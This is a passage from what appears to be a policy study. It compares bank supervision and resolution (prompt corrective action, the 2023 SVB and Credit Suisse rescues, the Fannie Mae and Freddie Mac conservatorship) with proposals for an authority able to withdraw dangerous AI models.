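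The San Francisco officials wanted a conservator to run Lincoln. Their superiors in Washington refused, saying the case against its managers was not conclusive, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Washington also threw out the examiners' report and took Lincoln away from the San Francisco office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiring of Ex-Government Officials Cited*. The government seized Lincoln on 14 April 1989. Lincoln eventually cost taxpayers $2.6 billion, according to a Los Angeles Times chronology (1991).

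It is hard to tell how much of the delay the senators caused. Rosemary Stewart, a former enforcement director in Washington, blamed the delay on the difficulty of building a strong case. Regulators had to show that Lincoln was badly run, which is a matter of judgment, and under such a standard an official can give in to pressure while sincerely believing he is being cautious. Gray also admitted that he did not tell the senators at the time that he thought their demands were improper (Los Angeles Times, *Kept Outrage in Check, Gray Says*, 1990).

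In the same decade, the FDIC, which was better shielded, had far smaller losses on a similar problem. It insured mutual savings banks, which also held old fixed-rate mortgages, and it closed some, limited the growth of others and allowed a little forbearance. The Bank Board had similar legal powers, but the White House budget office controlled its staffing. In 1984 the Bank Board's examiners earned an average of $24,775, against $32,505 at the FDIC, which also had enough money to close failing banks. The comparison is rough, because the FDIC wrote this account of its own success and had fewer institutions to deal with. Still, it supports insulation, and suggests that insulation includes money and staff as well as job security.

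Insulation was not enough, however. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 72 banks that had struggled to meet minimum capital standards under the three federal bank regulators. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. In about half the cases, the process neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the problem. GAO judged that the regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases. It proposed a "tripwire system" in which specific unsafe practices would require prompt and forceful action.

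### The capital ladder

Congress enacted a version of this, called prompt corrective action, in December 1991. It based the tripwires on capital, although the auditors had suggested basing them on unsafe practices. A bank with $100 in assets and $92 in debts has $8 of capital, and its owners lose that $8 before depositors or their insurer lose anything.

Regulators measure capital in several ways. Risk-based ratios divide capital by the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Tier 1 capital includes only the more dependable kinds, mainly shareholders' equity, and the leverage ratio divides it by all assets without weighting. A bank falls into a lower category if it misses any of its current category's minimums. The table shows the ratios in 2011, from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Regulators have since raised some of them.

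| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Ordinary supervision |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Recovery plan and limits on growth |
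| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulator must impose at least one stronger measure |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Receiver, normally within 90 days |

Under Title 12 of the U.S. Code (*Banks and Banking*), the duties grow as capital falls. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and any company that controls it must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, open branches or enter new lines of business. These limits apply while the owners still have some money at stake, to address the incentive to gamble.

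At a significantly undercapitalized bank, the regulator must choose from a list of measures. It can make the bank sell new shares, merge, shrink, pay lower interest on deposits, or dismiss directors and executives. The statute presumes that the regulator will use some of these, including a forced share sale or merger, unless it finds that they would not help. The bank cannot pay bonuses to its senior executives without the regulator's written approval.

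A bank is critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity is 2% of its assets or less. Tangible equity excludes goodwill and most other assets that can't be sold separately. Congress set this line above zero so that regulators would close a bank while it could still, in principle, pay everyone. Within 90 days of a bank reaching the line, its regulator must appoint a receiver, or a conservator if the FDIC agrees. The regulator can do something else only if it explains in writing why the alternative is better and the FDIC agrees. This permission expires after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new finding.

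The law becomes stricter if the bank does not recover. If the bank is still below the 2% line on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it crossed that line, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, has kept to its plan, has profits or a lasting upward trend in earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The head of the regulator and the FDIC's chair must also both certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

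Agencies usually need consent to act, but under this rule the regulator needs consent to delay closing a weak bank. A senator who wants a thrift left open therefore has to persuade two agencies, both of which must put their reasons in writing. This protection against political pressure is weaker if one politician can control both agencies, and the president appoints the heads of both.

The rule also leaves regulators some discretion. After a hearing, they may treat an unsafe bank as roughly one category worse than its capital implies, but they cannot use this power to lower the bank to the level where they must close it. They may also close a bank on other grounds, but are not required to.

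Congress also sought to deter late closures by requiring reviews of costly failures. If a failed bank costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised it must report on why the loss occurred and recommend changes, usually within six months. The report goes to Congress's auditors and to any member of Congress who asks, and the public can obtain it with few redactions. A supervisor who delays as a favor therefore knows that an investigator will review the file if the loss exceeds the threshold.

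### Closing a bank over a weekend

The authority that chartered a bank normally closes it. For a national bank this is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, and for a state bank it is the state's banking department. That authority appoints the FDIC as receiver, usually on a Friday evening. Federal regulators told GAO that state officials often have to close banks "in the face of significant pressure to forbear". Prompt corrective action gives those officials a procedure to follow and some defense against that pressure.

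Once appointed, the FDIC takes over the powers of the directors, managers and shareholders. It can run the bank, sell its loans, move its deposits to another bank and cancel contracts it finds burdensome, without the consent of owners or creditors. Courts generally may not stop it from using these powers, so owners who think the closure was unlawful have to sue afterwards. The FDIC pays insured depositors in full, up to $250,000 each. Uninsured depositors share in the proceeds from selling the bank's assets, ahead of other creditors. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

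The FDIC prefers to find a buyer before a bank closes. It confidentially invites healthy banks to bid, and the winner takes over the deposits and some or all of the loans. Branches often reopen on Monday under a new name, and customers keep using their cards. FDIC officials told GAO that the 90-day period gives buyers time to study the bank's books, which leads to higher bids. If nobody is ready to buy, the FDIC can move the business into a temporary bridge bank that it controls, or pay out the insured deposits.

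The least-cost test governs this choice. The FDIC must work out what each way of dealing with the bank would cost the insurance fund, at present value, and choose the cheapest. It may not protect uninsured depositors or bondholders if doing so would increase the fund's loss, except where losses to them would endanger the wider financial system. The test addresses another temptation to break a promise, in this case the promise not to rescue large creditors. These creditors watch a bank more closely if they expect to lose money when it fails, but once it has failed, they will want a rescue.

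### Elections and closures

Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied whether governments delay closures for political reasons. They followed large private banks in 21 emerging markets through the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years, enough to compare the timing of closures with elections. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or revoke its license before an election than after one.

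The pattern held after Brown and Dinç controlled for economic conditions and for each bank's finances. They needed these controls because bank failures could also follow elections if governments spend freely before the vote and the economy suffers afterwards. Before an election, the losses from closing a bank are visible but the cost of waiting is hidden, so politicians face the same situation as the official in the earlier worked example. The study did not cover the United States, and while it shows that politics affects the timing of closures, it does not show that a numerical rule would prevent this. The closest American parallel is the 1988 presidential campaign, in which the candidates almost ignored the thrift crisis. George H. W. Bush announced his plan to resolve it less than three weeks after taking office.

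In *Too Many to Fail*, Brown and Dinç (2011) also found that governments in these countries were less likely to close a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. Closing a bank is hardest when other banks are failing too, because few buyers remain and each failure frightens more depositors. A rule requiring early closure is most useful then, since officials can always argue that it is the wrong time to act.

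### The rule in the crisis of 2008

The American rule had an easy start, with no insured bank failures from June 2004 through January 2007. More than 300 insured banks then failed between 2007 and 2010, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO followed the 569 banks that fell to undercapitalized or lower between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure caused a loss to the fund. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had been dissolved at little or no cost, and only about 30 were open and healthy.

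The median loss at the 270 failed banks was 27.7% of assets. A bank closed at the 2% line should cost the fund little, so at most of these banks the assets must have been worth far less than the books showed. Another 25 banks failed without reaching the undercapitalized level, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' prior condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison group had only 25 banks, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

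It also cannot show what would have happened without the law, because the tripwires affect even banks that never reach them. FDIC officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. A developer would likewise stay careful if it believed the authority would step in. Losses before and after the law give a crude comparison. The FDIC estimates that the thrifts that failed from 1985 to 1988 cost their insurer about 45% of their assets. By GAO's figures, the 157 banks that failed in 2010 cost about 26%. Much of the gap may come from the thrifts' worse supervision and longer period of gambling, so the law can account for only part of it.

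The main weakness was that the rule was triggered by a fall in capital. A loan loses value when the borrower gets into trouble, but capital falls only when the bank admits the loss. Trouble was therefore visible in banks' loans long before it reached their capital. At the end of 2007, banks that later failed had bad loans and repossessed property worth 3.2% of their assets, against 1% at healthy banks, and by early 2009 the figures were 10.1% and 2.7%. Nearly half of the failed banks that went through the process had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less when they failed. Of the 270, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when regulators first applied the rule to them, so they had skipped its early steps.

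GAO examined 252 failed banks and found that supervisors had put more than 80% of them on a watch list in the two years before they failed, with a median of 631 days' warning. Supervisors often did little in response. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% among later failures. The best evidence in the crisis for a duty to act is that the same supervisors closed banks when the law required it but were slow to act on warnings when the law left the choice to them.

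The inspectors general reached a similar view of the trigger. The Fed's inspector general concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, but that its reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn had limited its effect (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) proposed one based on bad loans and other non-performing assets, which depositors could also monitor.

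An earlier trigger catches more healthy banks. Suppose 28 banks in 1,000 will fail within a year, about the base rate in GAO's model, and an early warning identifies 80% of them but also flags 10% of the healthy ones. It would flag about 22 banks that will fail and 97 that will not, so more than four out of five flagged banks would be sound. On that evidence, a rule can reasonably require an inspection or a plan, but not a receiver. The capital trigger had few false alarms, as the 30 or so banks that recovered suggest, mostly because it came late.

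### A ratio for AI developers

Capital works as a trigger because banks report it every quarter under common rules and it measures the loss that owners can absorb before the insurer pays. The training threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is about as easy to measure, but like a bank's total assets, it indicates size rather than safety. The "covered incident" trigger in the House's kill switch bill is closer to waiting until a bank is insolvent.

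A closer equivalent would be the margin between what a model can do and what its developer's safeguards can contain. Independent testers could measure how much of a cyberattack the model can carry out on its own, how often users get past its safeguards, and how hard its weights are to steal. As the margin shrank, the developer would have to submit a plan, then limit the model to approved users, and finally withdraw it.

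This would be a worse measure than capital. Testers have to guess which dangers to look for, and a single discovery can suddenly remove the margin, as officials feared the Fable 5 jailbreak had. Dangerous models may also be rarer than failing banks. If one model in 100 were dangerous, a test as accurate as the one above would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the models it flagged.

A regulator that can change the measure can also practice forbearance without admitting it, as the Bank Board did with goodwill. For banks, Congress fixed the 2% floor in the statute and left the higher thresholds to regulators, who did not change them between 1992 and 2011. Tests of AI models are unlikely to stay useful for that long, so Congress could instead require the authority to act on its own published ratings. A model in the worst category would come off the market within days unless the authority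 and a second agency agreed in writing to wait. Politicians would then press the authority to change its ratings, but any change would leave a record that an inspector general could examine after any serious incident.

### Money, staff and a buyer

Depositors barely notice most bank closures because the fund pays and another bank opens on Monday, so closures cause politicians little trouble. The thrift fund did not have the money to do this, and regulators had little reason to declare a thrift insolvent when they could not afford to close it.

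Just as the FDIC has to repay depositors, an AI authority would have to deal with the hospitals, banks and public offices that depend on the model it withdraws. A levy on developers could pay for engineers on call, secure computing capacity and moving essential customers to another system, though no levy could cover the damage from a catastrophe. In the earlier worked example, a fund that halved the cost of stepping in would make the threat to step in believable even if the decision-maker stayed the same.

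Developers who pay into such a fund might also want the authority to be strict with reckless rivals, since healthy thrifts and banks paid heavily for the failures of others. But the thrift industry fought hard in 1986 and 1987 against putting more money into its insurance fund, so developers may not want this strictness until after a disaster.

The hardest part of the FDIC's approach to replace is the buyer that takes over a failed bank's deposits. A deposit is the same product at every bank, but software built on one model may behave differently on another, and companies need time to test it. A rival that bought the withdrawn model would also take on its dangers. The best substitute is probably an older version from the same developer, which Anthropic's customers had in June. To arrange even this, the authority would need advance notice and preparations, including a list of critical customers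 and the access and technical knowledge to run the system if staff left. Large banks already file plans of this kind for their own failure.

The problem of having to close many firms at once would arise sooner in AI than in banking, because AI has only a handful of frontier developers. Different models can also share a dangerous ability, as Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 order suggested. If the leading models all met the trigger together, the authority would have no healthy developer to take over the customers, and officials would have the same argument for waiting that governments acted on in the 1990s, as Brown and Dinç found.

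## The bank rescues of March 2023

Within nine days in March 2023, officials in the United States and Switzerland each faced the failure of a large bank and dropped part of a plan lawmakers had made after an earlier crisis. The Americans did so under an exception Congress had written into banking law in 1991, while the Swiss government wrote new law over a weekend.

### Why Silicon Valley Bank's capital raised no alarm

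Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in Santa Clara, California, served technology start-ups and their investors. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), its assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% at 19 similar banks. When it failed, it was the 16th largest bank in the country, and about 88% of its deposits were uninsured.

Regulators must restrict and then close a bank as its capital falls past set thresholds, a duty called prompt corrective action. It never applied to SVB because the bank's reported capital stayed above those thresholds. SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose steeply in 2022. But banks may value bonds they intend to keep until maturity at roughly what they paid, and a bank of SVB's size could also leave losses on most of its other bonds out of its regulatory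 capital.

A bank with $100 in assets, $92 in deposits and $8 in capital loses $8, all of its capital, if $50 of the assets are bonds and their price falls by 16%. The bank still reports $8 of capital and counts as well capitalized. It can avoid taking the loss by holding the bonds until they repay in full, but if depositors leave, it has to sell bonds at the lower price to pay them. Depositors above the insurance limit who realize this have a strong reason to withdraw before the others.

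Supervisors had found weaknesses at SVB even though its capital ratios looked sound. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers, but also found that its own supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable SVB became as it grew and had done too little about the weaknesses they found. KQED reported that the review also blamed 2019 rule changes that spared all but the biggest banks strict scrutiny, and a shift toward less assertive supervision. Michael Barr, who led the review, had replaced the official who oversaw those changes, so he had some reason to stress them.

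GAO, which had no such stake, published a similar view the same day. Regulators knew of the problems at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days later, but did not escalate in time, according to RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). The FDIC had repeatedly found weaknesses since 2018 in Signature's planning for a loss of funding. In 2011 GAO had recommended triggers other than capital, and in 2015 it had urged regulators to make banks fix problems faster. FedFin (2023), a financial policy consultancy, thought GAO seemed frustrated that this advice had not prevented the failures.

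### From closure to exception in two days

California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday 10 March, citing inadequate liquidity and insolvency, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC first followed its ordinary rules and moved the insured deposits to a new institution, where customers could access them. Uninsured depositors had to wait for a share of whatever the sale of the bank's assets raised, because the least-cost test barred the FDIC from protecting them at the insurance fund's expense.

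Many of the depositors were businesses with staff to pay. Over the weekend, officials collected figures on withdrawals at other banks and found that several with large uninsured deposits were already struggling to pay customers who wanted their money out. FDIC and Federal Reserve staff gave six reasons for departing from the least-cost test: runs on other banks, pressure on banks' cash, less lending, missed payrolls, falling confidence and damage to the wider economy. Most of these reasons follow from the fear of more runs, so the case for the exception depended heavily on whether that fear was justified.

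The systemic-risk exception lets the FDIC set aside the least-cost test when it winds up a failed bank. At least two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, must then determine that applying the test would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the exception would avoid or reduce that harm.

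The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) describes several duties that follow the decision. The Secretary must document it and notify the responsible committees of Congress within three days. GAO must review every use, and banks must repay any loss to the fund through a special charge. A more recent law also requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its supervision of the bank.

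On Sunday 12 March, the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously to recommend the systemic risk exception. The Treasury Secretary invoked it for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed that day. The FDIC moved all deposits, insured and uninsured, into two bridge banks.

### Who paid for the uninsured depositors

The FDIC estimates that covering uninsured depositors cost $16.7 billion. It charged this to 110 banks that each had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits. According to a later GAO report, the failures had cost the FDIC's insurance fund an estimated $19 billion in all by the end of 2025.

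The FDIC's figures imply that about $164 billion of deposits at the two banks were uninsured. The guarantee therefore spared those depositors an average loss of roughly 10%. Delay in getting their money back may have been the greater danger, because a company that will eventually recover 90% of its deposits still can't use them to pay its staff while it waits.

It is unclear whether the exception was necessary. GAO judged that it probably helped prevent further instability, but the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending program on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects. A market measure of the risk that regional banks would default kept rising until the end of March, and First Republic, another of the 30 largest banks, failed on 1 May.

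The Congressional Research Service set out the case against the exception, which is that two mid-sized banks posed little danger by themselves, that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals, and that officials with broad emergency powers may act before anyone has proved the need. Protecting uninsured depositors also gave them less reason to check how their bank is run, but bondholders and shareholders were not protected.

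Officials had stretched the exception further before. They invoked it five times in 2008 and 2009, never for a bank in receivership, and two of those uses supported programs open to all banks, including healthy ones. Officials can quickly widen a narrow exception when they are frightened, and Congress did not narrow this one until 2010, after the crisis, when it limited the exception to banks that the FDIC is winding up.

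### Credit Suisse and the plan it passed

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two global banks. After the 2008 crisis, Swiss lawmakers required banks of that size to prepare for their own failure. The restructuring plan for Credit Suisse relied on a bail-in, in which the regulator writes down the shareholders' stake and turns certain bonds into new shares. The bank then has new capital without taxpayers' money and stays open under tighter control. If that failed, an emergency plan was meant to maintain payments, deposits and other services essential to the Swiss economy while the rest of the bank closed.

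FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, drew up the restructuring plan for Credit Suisse and assessed the bank's preparations each year. During 2022 the bank carried out dry runs and coordinated with foreign authorities. FINMA's *Resolution report 2023* (2023), published five weeks after the rescue, rated the bank's emergency plan ready to implement. Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) remarked that the bank had received full marks for its planning only months before its rescue.

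A parliamentary inquiry, which reported in December 2024, found that FINMA had criticized Credit Suisse several times since 2015 but could not assert its authority, according to SwissCommunity's *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*. In 2017, against the advice of the Swiss National Bank, FINMA also granted the bank a "regulatory filter" that eased its capital requirements and made it look better capitalized than it was. The inquiry accepted that the filter was lawful and public. In its *Annual Report 2024*, FINMA acknowledged the criticism that it had set no limit on the filter's duration or amount. The filter resembles the accounting changes that hid the losses of American thrifts, though FINMA granted it to only one bank.

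FINMA replied that it lacked the right tools. It wanted the power to levy fines, to hold named senior managers responsible and to intervene earlier, and the inquiry supported giving it more powers. A large firm may ignore letters from an independent regulator that cannot impose sanctions.

### The sale to UBS

On 15 March 2023, FINMA and the Swiss National Bank announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and that the central bank would lend to it if necessary, but customers kept withdrawing money. The next day the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, issued an emergency ordinance on liquidity aid, and by the end of the month Credit Suisse had borrowed 168 billion Swiss francs (CHF), which it repaid in full, according to AWP's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026).

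On Sunday 19 March the government announced that UBS, the country's other global bank, would take over Credit Suisse. To arrange this, it suspended parts of the merger law, which normally gives shareholders a vote. It also offered UBS a guarantee against losses of up to CHF 9 billion and a liquidity backstop of up to CHF 100 billion, as described in Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.

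At eight that evening the government added an article to its ordinance that let FINMA order the bank to write down its additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds. These bonds count toward a bank's capital because their terms allow the bank to cancel them in defined emergencies, and investors get a higher interest rate in return. FINMA had Credit Suisse cancel all CHF 16 billion of them. Shareholders, who usually lose everything before any bondholder loses anything, still received UBS shares. One shareholder got 533 UBS shares for his 12,000 Credit Suisse shares, according to *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen* (2025), a press release from the Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht).

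### Why the officials dropped the plan

Officials believed Credit Suisse could not last beyond the weekend. A Federal Administrative Court judgment (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025) records the view that the bank could no longer regain the trust of markets and customers on its own. A bail-in would have raised its capital, but Credit Suisse already met its capital requirements and was losing deposits because people did not trust it. After a bail-in, it would still have needed a great deal of cash, as well as confidence that foreign courts would accept the cancellation of its bonds.

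Moneycab's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* reports that FINMA later concluded that the emergency plan alone could not have secured the bank's essential services and international financial stability. Swissinfo reported that Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, had defended the planning in the agency's 2023 report on the five big banks because it gave the authorities options that had not existed ten years before. His point is fair, because a government with a workable fallback can bargain harder with a buyer.

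An expert group's report, published by the Swiss Federal Department of Finance, recognized the progress since 2008 but observed that the authorities "chose not to implement the prepared resolution plan". FINMA had said the plan was ready. Critics can ask why, in that case, nobody used it, and if using it would have caused an international crisis, the rating was wrong. The dry runs could test the bank's systems and paperwork, but not whether ministers would go through with the plan on a Sunday night while other banks were failing abroad.

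The experts also warned that this solution can't work again because no other large Swiss bank could take over UBS if it failed, according to finews.asia's *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power*.

### The bondholders in court

About 3,000 investors appealed against the write-down in 360 proceedings. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled FINMA's order in a case brought by three of them. The court reasoned that the bonds' terms allowed a write-down to meet a need for capital, but Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements that weekend (Bahar, 2025, *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*). In the judges' view, the state's loans and guarantees served a different purpose, which was to deal with the loss of deposits and ease the sale. Credit Suisse itself had stated in an email at 4:24 p.m. that Sunday that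 the terms did not allow a write-down.

The judges then rejected the emergency article. They found that it was too vague about when FINMA could act and that the write-down was an expropriation without compensation. They also held that the government must decide for itself whether the conditions for using its emergency power are met, and may not hand that power to FINMA.

Bahar thought the court had looked at the write-down in isolation. Together with the CHF 9 billion guarantee, the write-down gave UBS a cushion of CHF 25 billion, without which the sale would have collapsed or cost the state more. The bonds were trading at about 30% of face value before that weekend, so investors knew the risk. He also argued that the government had made the emergency decision itself and left FINMA, which holds this power in normal times, only to apply it. If ministers had applied it themselves, critics would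 probably have accused them of taking over the regulator's job.

Other critics sided with the court. *Auch Not kennt Recht* (2025), published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, welcomed the ruling as a check on a government that had relied on emergency powers too readily for 25 years, and argued that the constitution still binds ministers in a crisis.

FINMA and UBS took the case to the Federal Supreme Court, which had not ruled by 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). Until the court rules, the bondholders won't know whether they will get anything. Even if they win, Bahar expects the practical consequences to stay unresolved for years, because it is unclear whether anyone can revive cancelled bonds or who would owe compensation.

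The Supreme Court has sided with the government in related cases. In October 2025 it dismissed a claim for CHF 140,783 by the shareholder with the 533 UBS shares. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) reports that in its written reasons, published in September 2026, the court accepted that the conditions for emergency law existed. The court also upheld the cancellation of bankers' bonuses, but under an ordinary provision of banking law. Neither ruling settles whether the government could let FINMA cancel a debt on a few hours' notice.

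### An exception for a model that customers depend on

The American exception resembles Lohmann's model, in which a government can overrule a delegated decision, but only at a cost. Officials could depart from the rule, but they had to persuade two boards and a cabinet secretary and document the decision for auditors. GAO published its first review less than seven weeks later. The Swiss parliamentary inquiry took 21 months. Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Swiss Supreme Court refused to let bondholders see records of FINMA's talks with UBS.

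Requiring several signatures makes favors harder to obtain, as does the rule that two agencies must agree before a failing bank can stay open. Multiple signatures protect much less against shared fear, because everyone who signs sees the same alarming figures on the same weekend. The officials who signed in 2023 also paid none of the $16.7 billion, so the main risk they faced was public criticism.

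Officials used the exception to change how the FDIC treated SVB's customers, but they left the closure in place, and shareholders and managers still lost the bank. Congress could set the same limit in a law on AI developers. If an authority had to withdraw a model that hospitals and government offices rely on, an exception could let named users keep using it for a few weeks under the authority's control, while the developer lost the right to run or sell it. The authority's board and a second agency would have to approve the exception by two-thirds votes, and auditors would publish their review within a few months.

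The comparison has a serious limit, because guaranteeing deposits costs money while keeping a dangerous model in service prolongs the danger. An AI exception should therefore be narrower than the banking one, cover a closed list of users and expire quickly.

Paying for continued access would also be harder. The FDIC spread its charge over 110 banks, but a levy on frontier developers would fall on a few companies, including some that had been careful. Charging the users who keep their access would be fairer and would give them a reason to arrange a backup. Without that charge, a hospital that expected to keep its access would care less about whether its supplier was safe, just as uninsured depositors may now care less about whether their bank is.

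Bank regulators could also act over a weekend, while branches were closed. AI services run all the time, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes. An authority would therefore need to decide before any emergency which users to protect.

### A plan that nobody has carried out

No country had used a bail-in plan on a bank as large and international as Credit Suisse, so the officials had to compare a sale they roughly understood with a plan whose consequences they could only guess.

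In the earlier worked example, an agency that values the averted harm at 15 steps in if doing so costs 10. Suppose instead that nobody has tried the plan, and that it is equally likely to cost 5 or 30. The average cost is 17.5, which is more than 15, so the agency does nothing, despite a 50% chance that the plan would have cost only 5. A rehearsal that revealed the true cost would let the agency act if it was 5 and look for another plan if it was 30.

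Developers can make the same guess about which plans the government will use. In that example, racing was worth 4 − 12*p* to a developer, where *p* is the chance that the government steps in. A small developer that puts *p* at 0.9 will be careful. One whose models run in ministries and hospitals may put it at 0.2, which makes racing worth 1.6. The threat then doesn't deter the developer whose failure would do the most damage, and every developer gains from becoming hard to switch off. The Congressional Research Service noted a similar advantage for large banks, because depositors may expect the government to rescue a large bank but not a small one.

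Developers also have no precedent to judge by, since nobody has tried to take control of a company whose AI systems governments and markets use every day.

Switzerland responded by preparing more than one option. Hirt (2026) reports in *Finanzmarktaufsicht* that FINMA now wants the law to allow the sale of a whole bank by official order, or its break-up through several sales, so that the authorities can avoid emergency law next time. In November 2026 FINMA judged UBS's preferred plan workable. It had also rated Credit Suisse's emergency plan ready, so a developer or a bank could reasonably discount the new judgment. Moneycab reported that the UBS plan still depends on a large state liquidity backstop.

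For AI, legislators could write conservatorship, supervised operation for essential users and forced transfer into law before any of them is needed, each with its own trigger. The bond case shows why one trigger may not be enough, since FINMA's power was tied to a shortage of capital but the bank collapsed because it lost people's trust. An AI law with a single measure of danger could similarly leave the authority arguing for years over whether the condition had been met.

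The authority could also rehearse with real systems. Government offices could switch to a backup model for one day a year, with the officials who would have to sign the order taking part. This would show which services break, how long repairs take and what the order would cost. Smaller developers and older models would give the authority some practice at lower risk, as the hundreds of small banks that failed after 2007 did for the FDIC. That practice may not transfer to the largest cases, though.

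Selling a failed AI developer to a rival would be tempting because, as when UBS bought Credit Suisse, a working company could take over by Monday. Switzerland is now arguing with UBS over how much capital the enlarged bank must hold, and people there debate whether UBS could or should leave the country. A government that sold one AI developer to another would depend more heavily on the buyer, and would have fewer potential buyers left if that company later became dangerous.

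## The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the price in accountability

The Swiss authorities sold Credit Suisse partly because nobody had shown that a state could take over a bank of that size and keep it running. American officials have controlled two other large financial firms, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, since September 2008. The firms buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into bonds and sell the bonds to investors, which gives lenders money for new loans. Congress created both firms, but private shareholders own them. In 2007 their mortgage portfolios were worth about $5 trillion, almost half of the American mortgage market, the Supreme Court (2021) wrote in a ruling on the takeover.

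### Control within 38 days

Fannie and Freddie lost more in 2008 than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined. On 30 July 2008 President George W. Bush signed a law creating the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which had much of the independence that central banks have. A single director ran it for a five-year term, and the president could dismiss him only for cause. The agency charges the firms it regulates for its costs, which came to more than $311 million in 2020, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money. It can veto the firms' new products, order them to sell assets and cap their executives' pay. If a firm meets certain benchmarks of financial risk or other criteria, the director can also make the agency the firm's conservator or receiver.

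The director used that power on 6 September, with the consent of both boards, according to FHFA's *Conservatorship*. The agency took over the powers of the shareholders, directors and managers. It left most daily business to the boards and managers, who need its approval on matters it specifies. The firms went on buying mortgages. On 7 September the Treasury promised each firm up to $100 billion.

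A new agency took control of two enormous companies 38 days after it was created. This is good evidence that a legal power, prepared in advance and backed with money, lets officials act quickly. It is much weaker evidence for insulating an agency from political pressure, because the Treasury supported the takeover and paid for it, so the director never had to decide whether to act against the wishes of the president's cabinet.

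### How the Treasury's terms changed

In return for its promise, the Treasury received special shares in each firm that paid a yearly dividend. The shares gave it a $1 billion claim on each firm, which grew by a dollar for every dollar that firm drew, and the dividend was 10% of the claim. If a firm closed, the Treasury would collect its claim before any other shareholders were paid. The Treasury also got the right to buy 79.9% of each firm's common stock at a nominal price.

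By the middle of 2012 the firms had drawn over $187 billion from the Treasury, so they owed it about $19 billion a year in dividends. They often didn't have the cash, and drew more from the Treasury to pay the dividend, which increased the next one. About $26 billion of what they had drawn went straight back to the Treasury in this way.

In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with what critics call the net worth sweep. Every quarter each firm had to hand over its entire net worth above a small reserve, and it paid nothing if it had no surplus. The firms then recovered, and they paid $130 billion in 2013, over $40 billion in 2014, almost $16 billion in 2015 and almost $15 billion in 2016. The old formula would have cost them at least $124 billion less over those four years.

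By May 2019 the firms had paid the Treasury $292 billion in dividends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2019). This was far more than they had drawn by 2012, but it didn't reduce the Treasury's claim, because a dividend is a return on an investment, not a repayment. Since 2021 the firms have been allowed to keep their profits, but the Treasury's claim grows by the amount they keep. It has reached roughly $388 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*.

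The sweep had a defensible purpose, since the Treasury's funding promise was due to become limited again after 2012 and dividends might have used up the money meant for emergencies. But the sweep also resembles the patent example, in which the government is tempted to withdraw its protection once the invention exists. Shareholders who kept their stakes through the bad years hoped for a recovery, and when it came, the government took the proceeds. Investors would remember this if the state ever took control of an AI developer and then asked them for new capital.

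### Eighteen years without an exit

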